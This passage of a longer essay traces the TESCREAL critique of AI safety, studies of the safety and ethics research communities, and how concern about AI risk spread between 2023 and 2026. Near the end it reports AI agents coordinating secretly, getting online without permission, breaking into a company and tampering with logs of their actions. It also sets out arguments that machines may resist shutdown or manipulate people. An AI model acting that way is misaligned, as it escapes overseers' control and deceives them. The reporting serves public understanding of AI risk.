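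The best-known of these critics are the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres. Gebru lost her job at Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Torres used to work with some of the people the two now criticise. In 2019 Torres and thirteen others published a paper on the long-term trajectories of human civilisation. Two of the co-authors, Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg, had been regulars on the Extropians' mailing list. In 2020 Torres and Beard published their history of existential risk studies, which divides the field into three waves.

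The acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmism is the hope that intelligent life will merge with its technology and spread through the universe. Rationalism here means the outlook of the community around LessWrong, not the philosophy of Descartes. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru and Torres coined the acronym while Torres was editing the site's series "Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century". They began using it publicly in 2023, and the journal *First Monday* published their paper in April 2024.

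### What Gebru and Torres claim

Gebru and Torres want to explain how artificial general intelligence (AGI) became a leading goal of the AI industry. Their explanation makes four claims:

1. The values behind much of the race for AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century.
2. The seven movements overlap, with shared origins and many of the same leading figures.
3. They share a hope for a utopia that superintelligent machines will bring about.
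4. People who build AGI use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability for systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a DAIR web page that summarises the paper, says that the racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism of the old eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI and lead to harmful systems.

Gebru and Torres end the paper by urging researchers to work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, and to stop trying to build a system that is supposed to know everything. An engineer knows what loads a bridge must carry and can test for them, but nobody can list everything to test for in a machine meant to do anything. Jaiswal's summary of the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), contrasts the "undefined" uses of AGI with the promise that it will be safe and benefit all of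 humanity.

This advice doesn't depend on who inspired AGI research, and many AI risk scholars could accept it. For now, MIRI also wants AI companies to stop building general systems that nobody knows how to make safe, though its reasons and long-term hopes differ from those of Gebru and Torres.

### The descent from eugenics

Eugenicists wanted to improve the inherited qualities of a population by influencing who had children. In the early twentieth century, several governments adopted the idea and sterilised people by force. Gebru and Torres see transhumanism as part of a second wave of eugenics, which relies more on new technology than on selective breeding.

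Transhumanism is historically linked to eugenics through the biologist Julian Huxley, a prominent British eugenicist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Globaia's guide to the TESCREAL bundle, based on the *First Monday* paper, dates the word to that year and the movement to the late 1980s. The movement's founders disagreed with the old eugenicists about who should decide. Max More's Extropians rejected coercive central control, which forced sterilisation requires. A critic can reply that a free market in genetic enhancement could also rank people and leave the poor behind without any government ordering it. That is a serious objection to transhumanism, but it concerns the social effects of enhancement and would be just as strong if Huxley had never written about the subject.

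Some AI risk scholars have written about improving human heredity. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* estimates how much selecting among embryos might raise children's IQ, and one supporter of the critique cited the book's discussion of genetic selection as proof that the link to eugenics is real. The discussion shows that the subject interested Bostrom, but the argument for AI risk concerns machines with the wrong goals and does not depend on any assumption about human genes.

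A second inheritance might matter more. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) write, in their account of the *First Monday* paper, that the bundle relies on early eugenicists' ideas about IQ and intelligence. If AI risk scholars had only extended the IQ scale upwards to superintelligence, anyone who doubted the scale would have reason to doubt their conclusion. Some do write this way, but neither Chalmers's argument nor Bostrom's needs such a scale. A machine could be dangerous because it is very good at planning or at designing other machines, even if no single number describes how intelligent it is.

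The history of statistics is a useful comparison. An older version of DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* recommends an article on how eugenics shaped statistics, a field whose founders included committed eugenicists. Researchers who measure racial bias in AI now use the methods those men developed. This history is a good reason to check a statistical method for assumptions that favour its inventors' prejudices, but not to think that a correlation calculated today is wrong.

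Likewise, if somebody estimates a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone, the origins of the idea cannot show that the true figure is 1 per cent or 50 per cent. But its origins can affect how much weight other people should give the estimate, because they show whether several experts reached their views independently.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of grave danger, or odds of one to nine, and that any expert is twice as likely to raise the alarm if the danger is real as if it is not. If three experts raise the alarm independently, the odds rise eightfold to eight to nine, or about 47 per cent. If two of them are repeating what they learned from the third, the odds only double to two to nine, or about 18 per cent. If the third was just passing on a claim from a mailing list that nobody had checked, the reader should go back to 10 per cent, but has no reason to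 go lower.

By this reasoning, the genealogy weakens any argument that relies on a consensus among people who trained together, but not one whose premises readers can check for themselves. Müller and Bostrom's survey is open to this objection because it drew most of its answers from the two men's own conferences.

### People, institutions and money

The claim that the movements share members is the easiest of the four to confirm, as the careers of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel show. One defender of the critique said that every label except perhaps "cosmist" would fit Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

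Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, extends this account to effective altruism. In *Effective Altruism*, an April 2023 working paper and draft chapter of a larger study, she argues that the movement's founders came from an online subculture that formed in the mid-2000s around Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Pearce, Hanson and Aubrey de Grey. She calls the movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism" and says that effective altruists use the cause of global poverty to attract newcomers, then persuade those who become more involved to care about AI and the far future instead.

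Her evidence for a shared style of argument is good. In 2002 the Singularity Institute asked on its website whether a small donation could do more good anywhere else. In 2006 de Grey argued that curing ageing would save more lives than any other work, since ageing kills over 100,000 people a day. Effective altruists later similarly compared charities by lives saved per dollar. But people with no interest in posthumans also make such comparisons. GiveWell recommended malaria nets on the basis of such a comparison, and its co-executive director declined to recommend the Singularity Institute.

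Gleiberman also lists grants by Open Philanthropy, including $8.3 million for anti-ageing research and $3 million for a laboratory that maps brains. She regards brain mapping as a first step towards digital minds. The anti-ageing grants do support an old transhumanist aim, but so does much ordinary medicine, and neuroscientists map brains for many reasons. She chose the grants as examples, so they can't show what share of the foundation's money goes to transhumanist projects.

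DAIR makes a similar claim about money. Its older page calls a $665 million gift to the Future of Life Institute a "TESCREAL donation" and quotes a news report that describes the institute as "a young nonprofit pushing for strict safety rules on artificial intelligence". The size of the gift supports the claim that a few rich donors can decide which risks receive attention. The news report's description fits less well with the claim that talk of safety helps developers evade accountability, because strict rules are a way to hold them accountable.

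Shared people and institutions are also weaker evidence of shared beliefs than the critics sometimes suppose. Torres co-wrote the 2019 paper with Hanson and Sandberg, but nobody would cite that as evidence of what Torres thinks in 2026. The same caution applies to a young engineer at a laboratory with a grant from Open Philanthropy. Globaia warns in its guide that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views it describes, and that many people working on AI do not know how close they are to the ideologies.

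### The posthuman hope

Gleiberman quotes effective altruists and AI risk scholars to show that the old hopes survived. In 2018 Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that if humanity never built AGI and never realised its potential, this would be "a tragedy comparable (on an astronomical scale) to AGI wiping us out". Bostrom told a reporter in 2015, a year after *Superintelligence* appeared, that it would be "a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed". In a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Michael Dickens worried that people might survive for millennia without leaving the solar system.

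These quotations are strong evidence about Soares and Bostrom, two central figures who both thought that a future without superintelligence would be a terrible loss. As Gleiberman points out, readers who had concluded from *Superintelligence* that Bostrom opposed building such machines were mistaken. It is harder to say how many others agree with the two men. Gleiberman acknowledges in a footnote that effective altruists hold diverse views and that she is describing the predominant one, but she does not report a survey to show that it predominates.

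*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) distinguishes a concept from a conception. Nearly everyone accepts the concept of justice, but social groups hold different conceptions of it, depending on their views of fairness or desert. AI safety also has different conceptions. On one, the point of making AI safe is to reach a posthuman future, and the critics are right to identify this conception and ask whether anyone else wants that future. On another, the point is to stop a machine from killing people or helping someone else to do so, and objections to the first conception are not reasons to reject this one.

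Torres has also compared effective altruists with "effective accelerationists", who want AI companies to go faster. In an article that DAIR recommends, Torres concludes that "their respective visions of the future are more or less identical." If so, the two groups disagree about how to reach that future alive. Even people who do not want to live among posthumans have a large stake in which group is right about the danger.

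### Warning as inoculation

Gleiberman's most original contribution is her explanation of why people who love a technology would spend years warning about it. She borrows the idea of inoculation from the French critic Roland Barthes and the communication scholar Vincent Mosco. Just as a vaccine uses a weakened form of a disease to protect the body from the real one, a project's promoters may admit some of its faults early, in a form they can control, to protect it from more damaging criticism.

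By the late 1990s, she argues, the Extropians' libertarian politics and unlimited optimism embarrassed transhumanists who wanted the public to take them seriously. Some responded by presenting transhumanism as a way to save lives. A more effective response was to present themselves as the people most worried about AI and biotechnology, which answered the charge of naive optimism. It also led politicians and journalists to ask how to build a safe superintelligence instead of whether anyone should build one.

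Her best documentary evidence is a 2002 essay by James Hughes, then secretary of the World Transhumanist Association. Hughes urged transhumanists to give up their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make the new technologies safe, effective and fairly distributed. He expected this to win them allies. So at least one leader of the movement recommended talking about safety partly for strategic reasons, but he meant the ordinary safety of medical and other products, not the risk of human extinction.

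The timing of other warnings is harder to explain as an attempt to improve transhumanism's reputation. Good wrote about the extermination of the human race in 1959, when there was no transhumanist movement to protect. Yudkowsky's early papers show him becoming worried while he was trying to design an AI, and he recalls resisting this concern because it would delay his project. Either man might still have had mixed motives.

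Gleiberman also thinks that "intelligence explosion" and "AGI" replaced "the Singularity" to create distance from the early singularitarians. This is partly right, as MIRI's change of name and Bostrom's choice of words show. But Good's "intelligence explosion" is older than Vinge's "Singularity", and Kurzweil had given AI risk scholars another reason to prefer Good's term by making "singularity" mean something they did not believe.

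She is less careful with some of Bostrom's arguments. She says he argues that people should plan as if superintelligent AI will arrive within fifty years because nobody can prove that it won't. The 2003 passage she quotes says only that there is no warrant for dismissing this possibility and that it "merits serious attention". People can take a possibility seriously without planning as if it will happen. Her broader complaint is that politicians have limited attention, and that a vivid story about the future can divert it from existing problems. That could be true even if Bostrom's reasoning is sound.

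Her point about inevitability is stronger. Bostrom said in 2018 that superintelligent AI "will happen" unless some disaster destroys humanity first, but he also treats the permanent failure to develop such technology as a catastrophe that people should worry about. Worrying that people will choose not to build it makes sense only if its arrival isn't certain. And if people do have that choice, anyone who proposes to make the technology safe has to explain why they should build it at all. MIRI treats not building it as a real option and has called for a halt.

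That call is also the main difficulty for the inoculation thesis. According to the thesis, warnings serve to protect the AGI project, but MIRI, one of the oldest organisations in the field, now wants governments to stop it. Gleiberman could answer that MIRI still hopes for a good superintelligence one day. But then optimism about AI, moderate concern and a campaign to ban it would all count as promoting it, and nothing people did could show whether the thesis was true of them.

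The thesis works better as a claim about effects than about motives. Gleiberman compares the warnings to the "missile gap", the false American belief during the Cold War that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, which led the United States to build more. Her main example in AI is OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy gave $30 million in 2017 as part of its work on AI risk. Effective altruists admired OpenAI as a charity that would develop AI safely, but it then released ChatGPT and set off a race to build larger models. She also cites Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher who worked at two organisations funded by Open Philanthropy and co-founded a company whose robots replace warehouse workers.

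Donors who wanted to reduce the danger therefore helped finance a company that greatly sped up AI development. Gleiberman allows that the harm may be inadvertent. It is hard to know how much difference the grant made, because Google and others were already spending heavily on the same kind of research, and OpenAI soon raised far more from investors than Open Philanthropy had given it.

A belief in the singularity may help to explain why some founders started AI companies, but the prospect of profit is enough, without transhumanism, to explain why so many other people invested in them. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. The institute, which studies the power of technology companies, describes the logic as "straightforwardly commercial" and treats the excitement about AGI largely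 as marketing.

### Replies to the acronym

Hughes, whose essay Gleiberman used as evidence, was one of the first to answer Gebru and Torres. By 2023 he was executive director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which published his essay with the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh, "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They argued that the critics had combined philosophies with incompatible beliefs into one reactionary bundle, supposedly promoted by a cabal of Silicon Valley elites. They called this a left-wing conspiracy theory and an excuse for lazy scholarship. They agreed that the philosophies have flaws, and wanted the political left to develop its own futurism.

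Hughes had experience with incompatible beliefs, having spent years arguing with libertarian transhumanists, and Gleiberman's own history describes the split. The early singularitarians wanted to build a superintelligence as fast as possible, while MIRI wants everyone to stop trying to build one. Max More told his readers to dismiss gloom, while AI risk scholars study possible catastrophes professionally.

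But movements can disagree fiercely and still share an ancestry and a set of assumptions, as Catholics and Protestants do. Calling the critique a conspiracy theory is also too strong for the version in Globaia's guide, in which many of the people involved don't know of any connection. The label fits Gleiberman's version better, because her Trojan horse metaphor implies deliberate concealment. But she does not show that anyone hid their aims. Hughes published his strategy under his own name, and Bostrom stated his hopes in academic papers.

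The two men continued to dispute the acronym in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), a podcast on technology and progress. They discussed what is wrong with it and whether it makes sense to worry about a transhuman future while present technologies need attention, a question that applies to AI risk scholars as much as to their critics.

AI risk writers mostly complained that the acronym did not describe them. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist, though the label implied he was close to them. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay in a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Brennan asks whether anyone learns anything from the label. Brennan objects that Gebru and Torres treat the seven philosophies as a monolithic movement, and that Torres takes philosophers' thought experiments out of context and presents them as plans.

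A fairly precise answer to Brennan's question is that a bundle is informative if knowing that people hold one of the beliefs makes it easier to predict whether they hold the others. This would be easy to test by asking a few thousand people working on AI, global health and other subjects what they think about uploading, future generations and the danger of AI. The seven beliefs would probably be correlated. Few people outside these circles think about uploading at all, so even a small number of enthusiasts would make AI risk scholars look unusual as a group. But if only one in five of these scholars wanted to become posthuman, the acronym would mislead anyone who applied it to an individual.

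In a more academic criticism, the philosopher Seth Lazar called the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and said it left out other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied in 2026 that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder". That addresses the complaint about tone, but the omission matters more. In the 1950s, decades before Extropianism, the founders of AI already wanted to build a generally intelligent agent. Transhumanists such as Goertzel helped to revive that ambition in the 2000s, when most researchers had turned to specialised systems. So the seven movements did not invent the goal of AGI, though they may explain much about who took it seriously when it was unfashionable.

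*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the critics' method to the critics themselves. It argues that their complaints about secular millenarianism repeat theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century over determinism and postmillennialism, the Christian belief that Christ will return after a long age of righteousness on Earth. The critics' objections might be correct even if the post is right about this history. Anyone who thinks it unfair to dismiss Gebru and Torres because of their ideas' theological origins should be just as slow to dismiss AI risk because its first scholars were Extropians.

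### Who works with whom

Several researchers have studied AI safety as a community, which helps test the critique's claims about people and institutions. According to Silva and Oduro, Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues describe it as an "epistemic community", a group united by shared methods, a focus on long-term and catastrophic risk, and overlapping funding sources. It developed mainly outside universities and has its own terminology. This is consistent with what Gebru and Torres say about overlapping institutions. A qualitative study like this can show how newcomers learn the field's assumptions, but not how many of them hope for a posthuman future.

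Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate safety researchers are from AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as discrimination and surveillance. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove accidental matches, which left 6,442 papers. They classified papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and those that matched both as mixed. They classified authors in the same way.

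Their main result is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations join two authors from the same side. The figure is 73.5 per cent for safety authors and 68.2 per cent for ethics authors. The total can be higher than both because a collaboration across the divide counts once in each group's figure but only once in the total. For example, if there were two collaborations between safety authors, two between ethics authors and one across the divide, each group would have 67 per cent of its collaborations on its own side, but the total would be 80 per cent.

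The three percentages fit together exactly if the calculation leaves out every link that involves a mixed author. That would be a large omission, because 2,328 of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection (51 per cent) are mixed. So the 83.1 per cent probably describes a gap between two groups of specialists and leaves out the mixed authors who fall between them. Some of those authors may be classed as mixed by accident, though, since a single stray keyword is enough.

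Other results suggest a real but moderate separation. Chains of up to five co-authors connect 16.9 per cent of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. The most connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the two sides, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that the connection is fragile. But the figure is still 52.9 per cent with shuffled labels, so most of this dependence on a few authors comes from the structure of the whole network rather than the divide between safety and ethics.

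Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and say that effective altruism heavily influences it, so they accept part of the critics' history. Their data can help show whether safety researchers form a separate community, but not why, and a shared ideology is only one possible reason. Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, and point to separate conferences, departments and funders. They also note that both communities broadly supported the 2023 call for a pause in AI development.

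### Whose harm counts as a catastrophe

Silva and Oduro's November 2026 study, the most recent large one, uses the TESCREAL critique as part of its theory. It starts from the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that the modern West treats one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as if he stood for all humans, and that it defined him partly by contrast with Black and Indigenous people. Silva and Oduro suspect that people in AI safety do something similar when they call some harms "catastrophe" and others "bias". To explain why this would happen, they cite the history that Gebru and Torres trace from eugenics.

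To test their suspicion, they collected 69,344 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept the 69,290 with a usable abstract, and stated in advance which results would contradict it. They used one language model to pick out papers on safety or ethics from their titles and abstracts, and a closely related model to check those papers and code them in detail. They defined safety narrowly, as research on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems, because AI companies use a similar definition when deciding which dangers require action.

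| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number in 2020 | 34 | 318 |
| Number in 2025 | 1,282 | 1,213 |
| Total, 2020 to 2025 | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Rely on automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Include studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Draw on systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

Safety research has clearly grown, which supports the critics' claim that a once marginal field has become powerful. Surprisingly, 72 per cent of the safety papers are about interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), attacking models to find their weaknesses, or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 papers, or 1.3 per cent, are mainly about deceptive AI, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or keeping control of an AI that may be working against its users. One is about the welfare of AI systems, a subject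 close to the old transhumanist interest in digital minds.

On this evidence, the published research looks more like the engineering programme of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* than anything from the Extropians' mailing list. But abstracts rarely explain why someone chose a subject. A researcher may study a language model's internals because she fears extinction, wants to debug the model, or sees that a company is hiring for that skill. The study also leaves out workshops, preprints and industry reports, where much safety research appears.

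Silva and Oduro's figure of 11.3 per cent leaves out abstracts that mention only catastrophic risk or harmful content in general, because they did not count these as mentioning harm to people. A paper about preventing a plague that could kill millions might therefore not count. The figure shows how rarely safety researchers write about harm to particular groups, but it cannot show that they are indifferent to people.

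Silva and Oduro found that eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race and none names Black communities. These low counts follow partly from their definitions, since they classed research on social bias in language models as ethics unless its authors treated it mainly as a safety problem. They acknowledge this and rely on three measures that they say do not depend on the classification. One is how often safety papers mention race. The other two concern the 254 papers in which race is a main subject. Only three of these describe the racial harm in the language of safety, and 55 per cent appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5 per cent of all the papers.

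The labels seem reasonably reliable. A model from another company relabeled a sample of the papers, and its labels matched the originals almost perfectly on which papers name Black communities. They matched less well on whether safety or ethics is central to a paper, so the totals are less certain than the findings on race.

Eugenics may not explain the result. The four general machine learning conferences publish 76.5 per cent of the papers in the study but only 11.8 per cent of those about race. They also publish thousands of papers on subjects with no connection to transhumanism, so the neglect of race may come from machine learning as a whole, which rewards work that a computer can score. Separating the two explanations would require comparing AI safety with a similar technical field that has no transhumanists in its past.

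Silva and Oduro also quote people who openly rank the dangers. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called the replacement of humans by more intelligent machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Extinction would kill Black people along with everyone else, so concern about it does not leave them out. But contrary to what Tegmark suggests, a present harm does not become less important because a larger one might happen later. How to divide money and effort between them depends on how likely the larger harm is and how much anyone can do about it.

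The division appears in the companies' own safety rules. Most require action when a model could help make weapons, carry out cyberattacks or escape human control, but set no similar limit for racial discrimination. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions, in the frameworks of Nvidia and Cohere. Nvidia's requires an independent ethics committee to review cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale".

Their most telling examples are safety methods that themselves cause harm. Several papers in the collection found that filters for toxic language, and training meant to make models behave well, work badly for racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The papers described this as an ethical problem. It is also a safety problem, because a filter that fails some of the people it is supposed to protect is unsafe, and its designers can test for the fault and repair it whatever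 they think about the singularity.

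## 2023 to 2026: new advocates of AI risk, and AI companies that speak of a singularity again

While Gebru and Torres were tracing the fear of AI back to the transhumanists, that fear spread to people who had never been transhumanists, and to some who had argued against the transhumanists. In the same years, the heads of several AI companies began to talk about the singularity, a word that MIRI and Bostrom had dropped about a decade earlier.

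### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement with hundreds of signatures. The signatories agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had proposed the format because more people could agree on one sentence than on a long letter.

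The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. More than 100 professors of AI also signed, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Kurzweil signed, and so did the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who had attacked the kind of human enhancement that Kurzweil looks forward to in his book *Enough* (2003). Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman signed too, although their 2009 panel had been sceptical about any large-scale loss of control.

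Signing the sentence committed people to little, because it gives no probability, date or mechanism. The signatures are good evidence that concern about extinction had spread far beyond transhumanists, but they don't show that the signatories were concerned for the same reasons.

Critics pointed out that some signatories were building or funding the technology they warned about. They suspected the companies of wanting to make their products look powerful or to shape regulation in their favour. Those motives may explain why a chief executive signed, but they do little to explain why McKibben did, or Hinton, who had announced four weeks earlier that he had left Google and could now speak freely.

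### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Hinton knew about the argument for AI risk long before he thought it urgent. At a conference in London in 2015, a *New Yorker* reporter heard him tell Bostrom that he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070, and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless" about what people would do with it. When Bostrom asked why he continued his research, Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was too sweet.

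By 2023 Geoffrey Hinton had changed his mind mainly about when machines would become more intelligent than people. He had thought this was thirty to fifty years away, and now thought it might be only five to twenty. He had compared how brains and computers learn. People pass on knowledge slowly, by talking and writing, but thousands of copies of one neural network can each learn from different data and then pool the changes. He also noticed that the best language models contained far more knowledge than any person had, although he estimated that they had only about a hundredth as many connections as a brain.

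Bengio explained his reasoning in several essays, starting with "How Rogue AIs May Arise" in May 2023. The table lists both men's reasons beside the three premises of the basic argument for AI risk.

| Premise | Hinton | Bengio |
|---|---|---|
| Machines may come to exceed human ability | Copies of a network can share what they learn at once, and people cannot | The brain is a biological machine, so engineers can in principle match it, and a computer would also have more memory and faster communication |
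| Their goals may not be human goals | A system that sets its own intermediate goals will find that more control helps with almost any task | Nobody knows how to give a machine goals that reliably include human well-being, and some people may give it harmful goals on purpose |
| People may find them hard to correct or switch off | A machine that has read everything written about manipulation could persuade people not to switch it off | A machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running |

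None of these reasons involves uploading, enhancement or a posthuman future. The closest is Bengio's premise that the brain is a machine, which both transhumanists and most biologists believe. The argument doesn't depend on that premise, because a person who believes in an immaterial soul can still accept that a machine without one might plan better than people do.

Hinton sometimes sounds like a transhumanist. In May 2023 he warned that it was quite conceivable that humanity was "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". Max More wrote almost the same thing in *The Extropian Principles*, but he wanted to speed up the transition.

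Their remedies also have older parallels. In 2025 Hinton suggested building machines that care about people the way a mother cares about her baby, because this was the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. Yudkowsky had called a similar aim Friendly AI. Bengio founded the organisation LawZero to develop a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not act. Karnofsky had made much the same distinction between tools and agents in 2012. Both ideas face the same difficulty, since users can save themselves work by letting a reliable tool act on its own answers.

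Hinton and Bengio therefore got part of the argument from others. Their agreement with Bostrom is weak evidence for his ideas about goals, because at least Hinton had learned of those ideas through him. It is better evidence that machines may soon exceed human ability, because both men based that judgment on their own decades of work with neural networks.

Donors also deliberately helped the movement grow, which accounts for some of its growth. According to Reporter.gr, which summarised a *Washington Post* article of September 2026, a few rich people from the technology industry had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on university gifts, fellowships and non-profit organisations concerned with AI safety. The same report traces the field's origins to online forums where effective altruists and transhumanists exchanged ideas. But it also quotes Seth Lazar, who had wanted people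 to focus on AI's more immediate harms and had doubted that the industry would ever build systems powerful enough to damage civilisation by themselves. By 2026 the systems' new capabilities had convinced him that independent, unruly AI agents might cause havoc within a year or two, though he still thought human extinction was a step too far.

### Religious and conservative opponents

*Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document on artificial and human intelligence published in January 2025, said that the danger of AI weapons threatening humanity's survival deserved serious attention. It also warned against putting a human product in the place of God. In May the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to President Trump supporting AI tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposing autonomous machines that are more intelligent than people and that nobody knows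 how to control.

Some American conservatives call transhumanism the enemy. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, employs Joe Allen as "transhumanism editor" on his programme *War Room*. In his book *Dark Aeon* (2023), Allen describes transhumanism as part of a war against humanity. In September 2025 Senator Josh Hawley told the National Conservatism Conference that Americanism and "the transhumanist revolution" could not coexist. At the same conference, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller said that the people building AI were transhumanists who saw the human species as a mere "bootloader" for superintelligence.

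These critics accept the danger of AI but reject every transhumanist hope, which shows that the argument for AI risk can be separated from transhumanism in practice as well as in logic. They also object to transhumanism whether or not AI is dangerous. If a perfectly safe superintelligence helped everyone become posthuman, Bostrom might call the result a success, but Hawley and Allen would still call it a disaster. Their view of what AI companies want is therefore close to Gebru and Torres's, although they have little else in common politically.

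In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Bannon and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. Because the prohibition was conditional, people could sign the call even if they disagreed about whether anyone should ever build a superintelligence. Someone who expects the public never to agree can treat the prohibition as permanent.

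### "Intelligence explosion" as a research term

In September 2026, 22 researchers used Good's phrase in the title of a policy paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026). The paper defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. The researchers include Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Horvitz, now at Microsoft. Toby Ord had used the term in a title a month earlier, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

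Chan and colleagues trace the idea to Good and Turing. In the main text, they cite nothing by Vinge, Kurzweil, Bostrom or Yudkowsky. They do cite Eric Drexler, who spoke at the first Singularity Summit, when they list atom-by-atom manufacturing among the possible benefits of faster progress.

They describe a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do research enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. They focus on software because a company can use an improved program almost immediately, while new chips and factories take years. They consider the process plausible partly because it has begun. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI systems carry out with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

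Whether this process speeds up or fades depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Chan and colleagues measure this with *r*, the returns to research effort once AI does all the research. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if *r* is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

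A simple model shows what the numbers mean. Suppose that the quality of AI software grows as the total research effort so far raised to the power *r*, and that the AI workforce grows in proportion to that quality. Each doubling of the workforce then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before:

| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|
| 1 | the same |
| 1.2 | about 11 per cent less |
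| 1.9 | about 28 per cent less |
| no diminishing returns | 50 per cent less |

The last row shows the calculation Yudkowsky made as a teenager, which left out diminishing returns. The estimates that Chan and colleagues cite imply a slower process that still accelerates.

They acknowledge that the estimates of *r* come from limited data and simplified models. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If those tests have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the available data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion, but nobody knows whether they do. Long training runs and tasks that are hard to automate could also slow progress.

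Chan and colleagues' account of the danger follows the basic argument closely. As people do less of the research, they may lose the chance and the skill to notice faults, and AI systems with the wrong goals might secretly corrupt their successors. They cite OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had told about 1,200 agents to complete security tests separately, but the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and tried to tamper with records of their actions. They write that a more serious loss of control could, at the extreme, lead to "the marginalization or extinction of humanity".

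The paper recommends that governments find out how far companies have automated their research, prepare ways of pacing it, and plan for the effects, but it does not call for a halt. This wording suited a group of co-authors that includes employees of two competing AI companies. The list of co-authors also shows that the older networks were still active. It includes Hilary Greaves, a philosopher who helped develop the case for strong longtermism, and Alan Chan, who works at GovAI, which began inside Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

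### Amodei and Altman describe the future

Dario Amodei, who had helped to write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, was running Anthropic when he published the essay "Machines of Loving Grace" in October 2024. In the essay, he explained why he had seldom written about AI's benefits. He disliked that some company leaders talked as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. He also thought the few people who discussed radical futures did so in too "sci-fi" a tone, with talk of uploaded minds and space exploration, which made it harder for others to take them seriously.

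He imagined powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it might achieve fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. That could mean preventing or curing most diseases, doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years, and giving people much more control over their weight, appearance and reproduction. He rejected the idea of an instant singularity because experiments and cell growth take time, and people have to change their laws and habits.

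Bostrom's 1998 list of transhumanist possibilities also includes vastly longer lives and treatments that reshape personality. In a footnote, Amodei wrote that uploading was almost certainly possible in principle, though probably not within the period he was discussing. He dropped the science-fiction vocabulary but kept several of the expectations behind it. He wrote about them mainly as medicine, though, and did not suggest that people should become posthuman.

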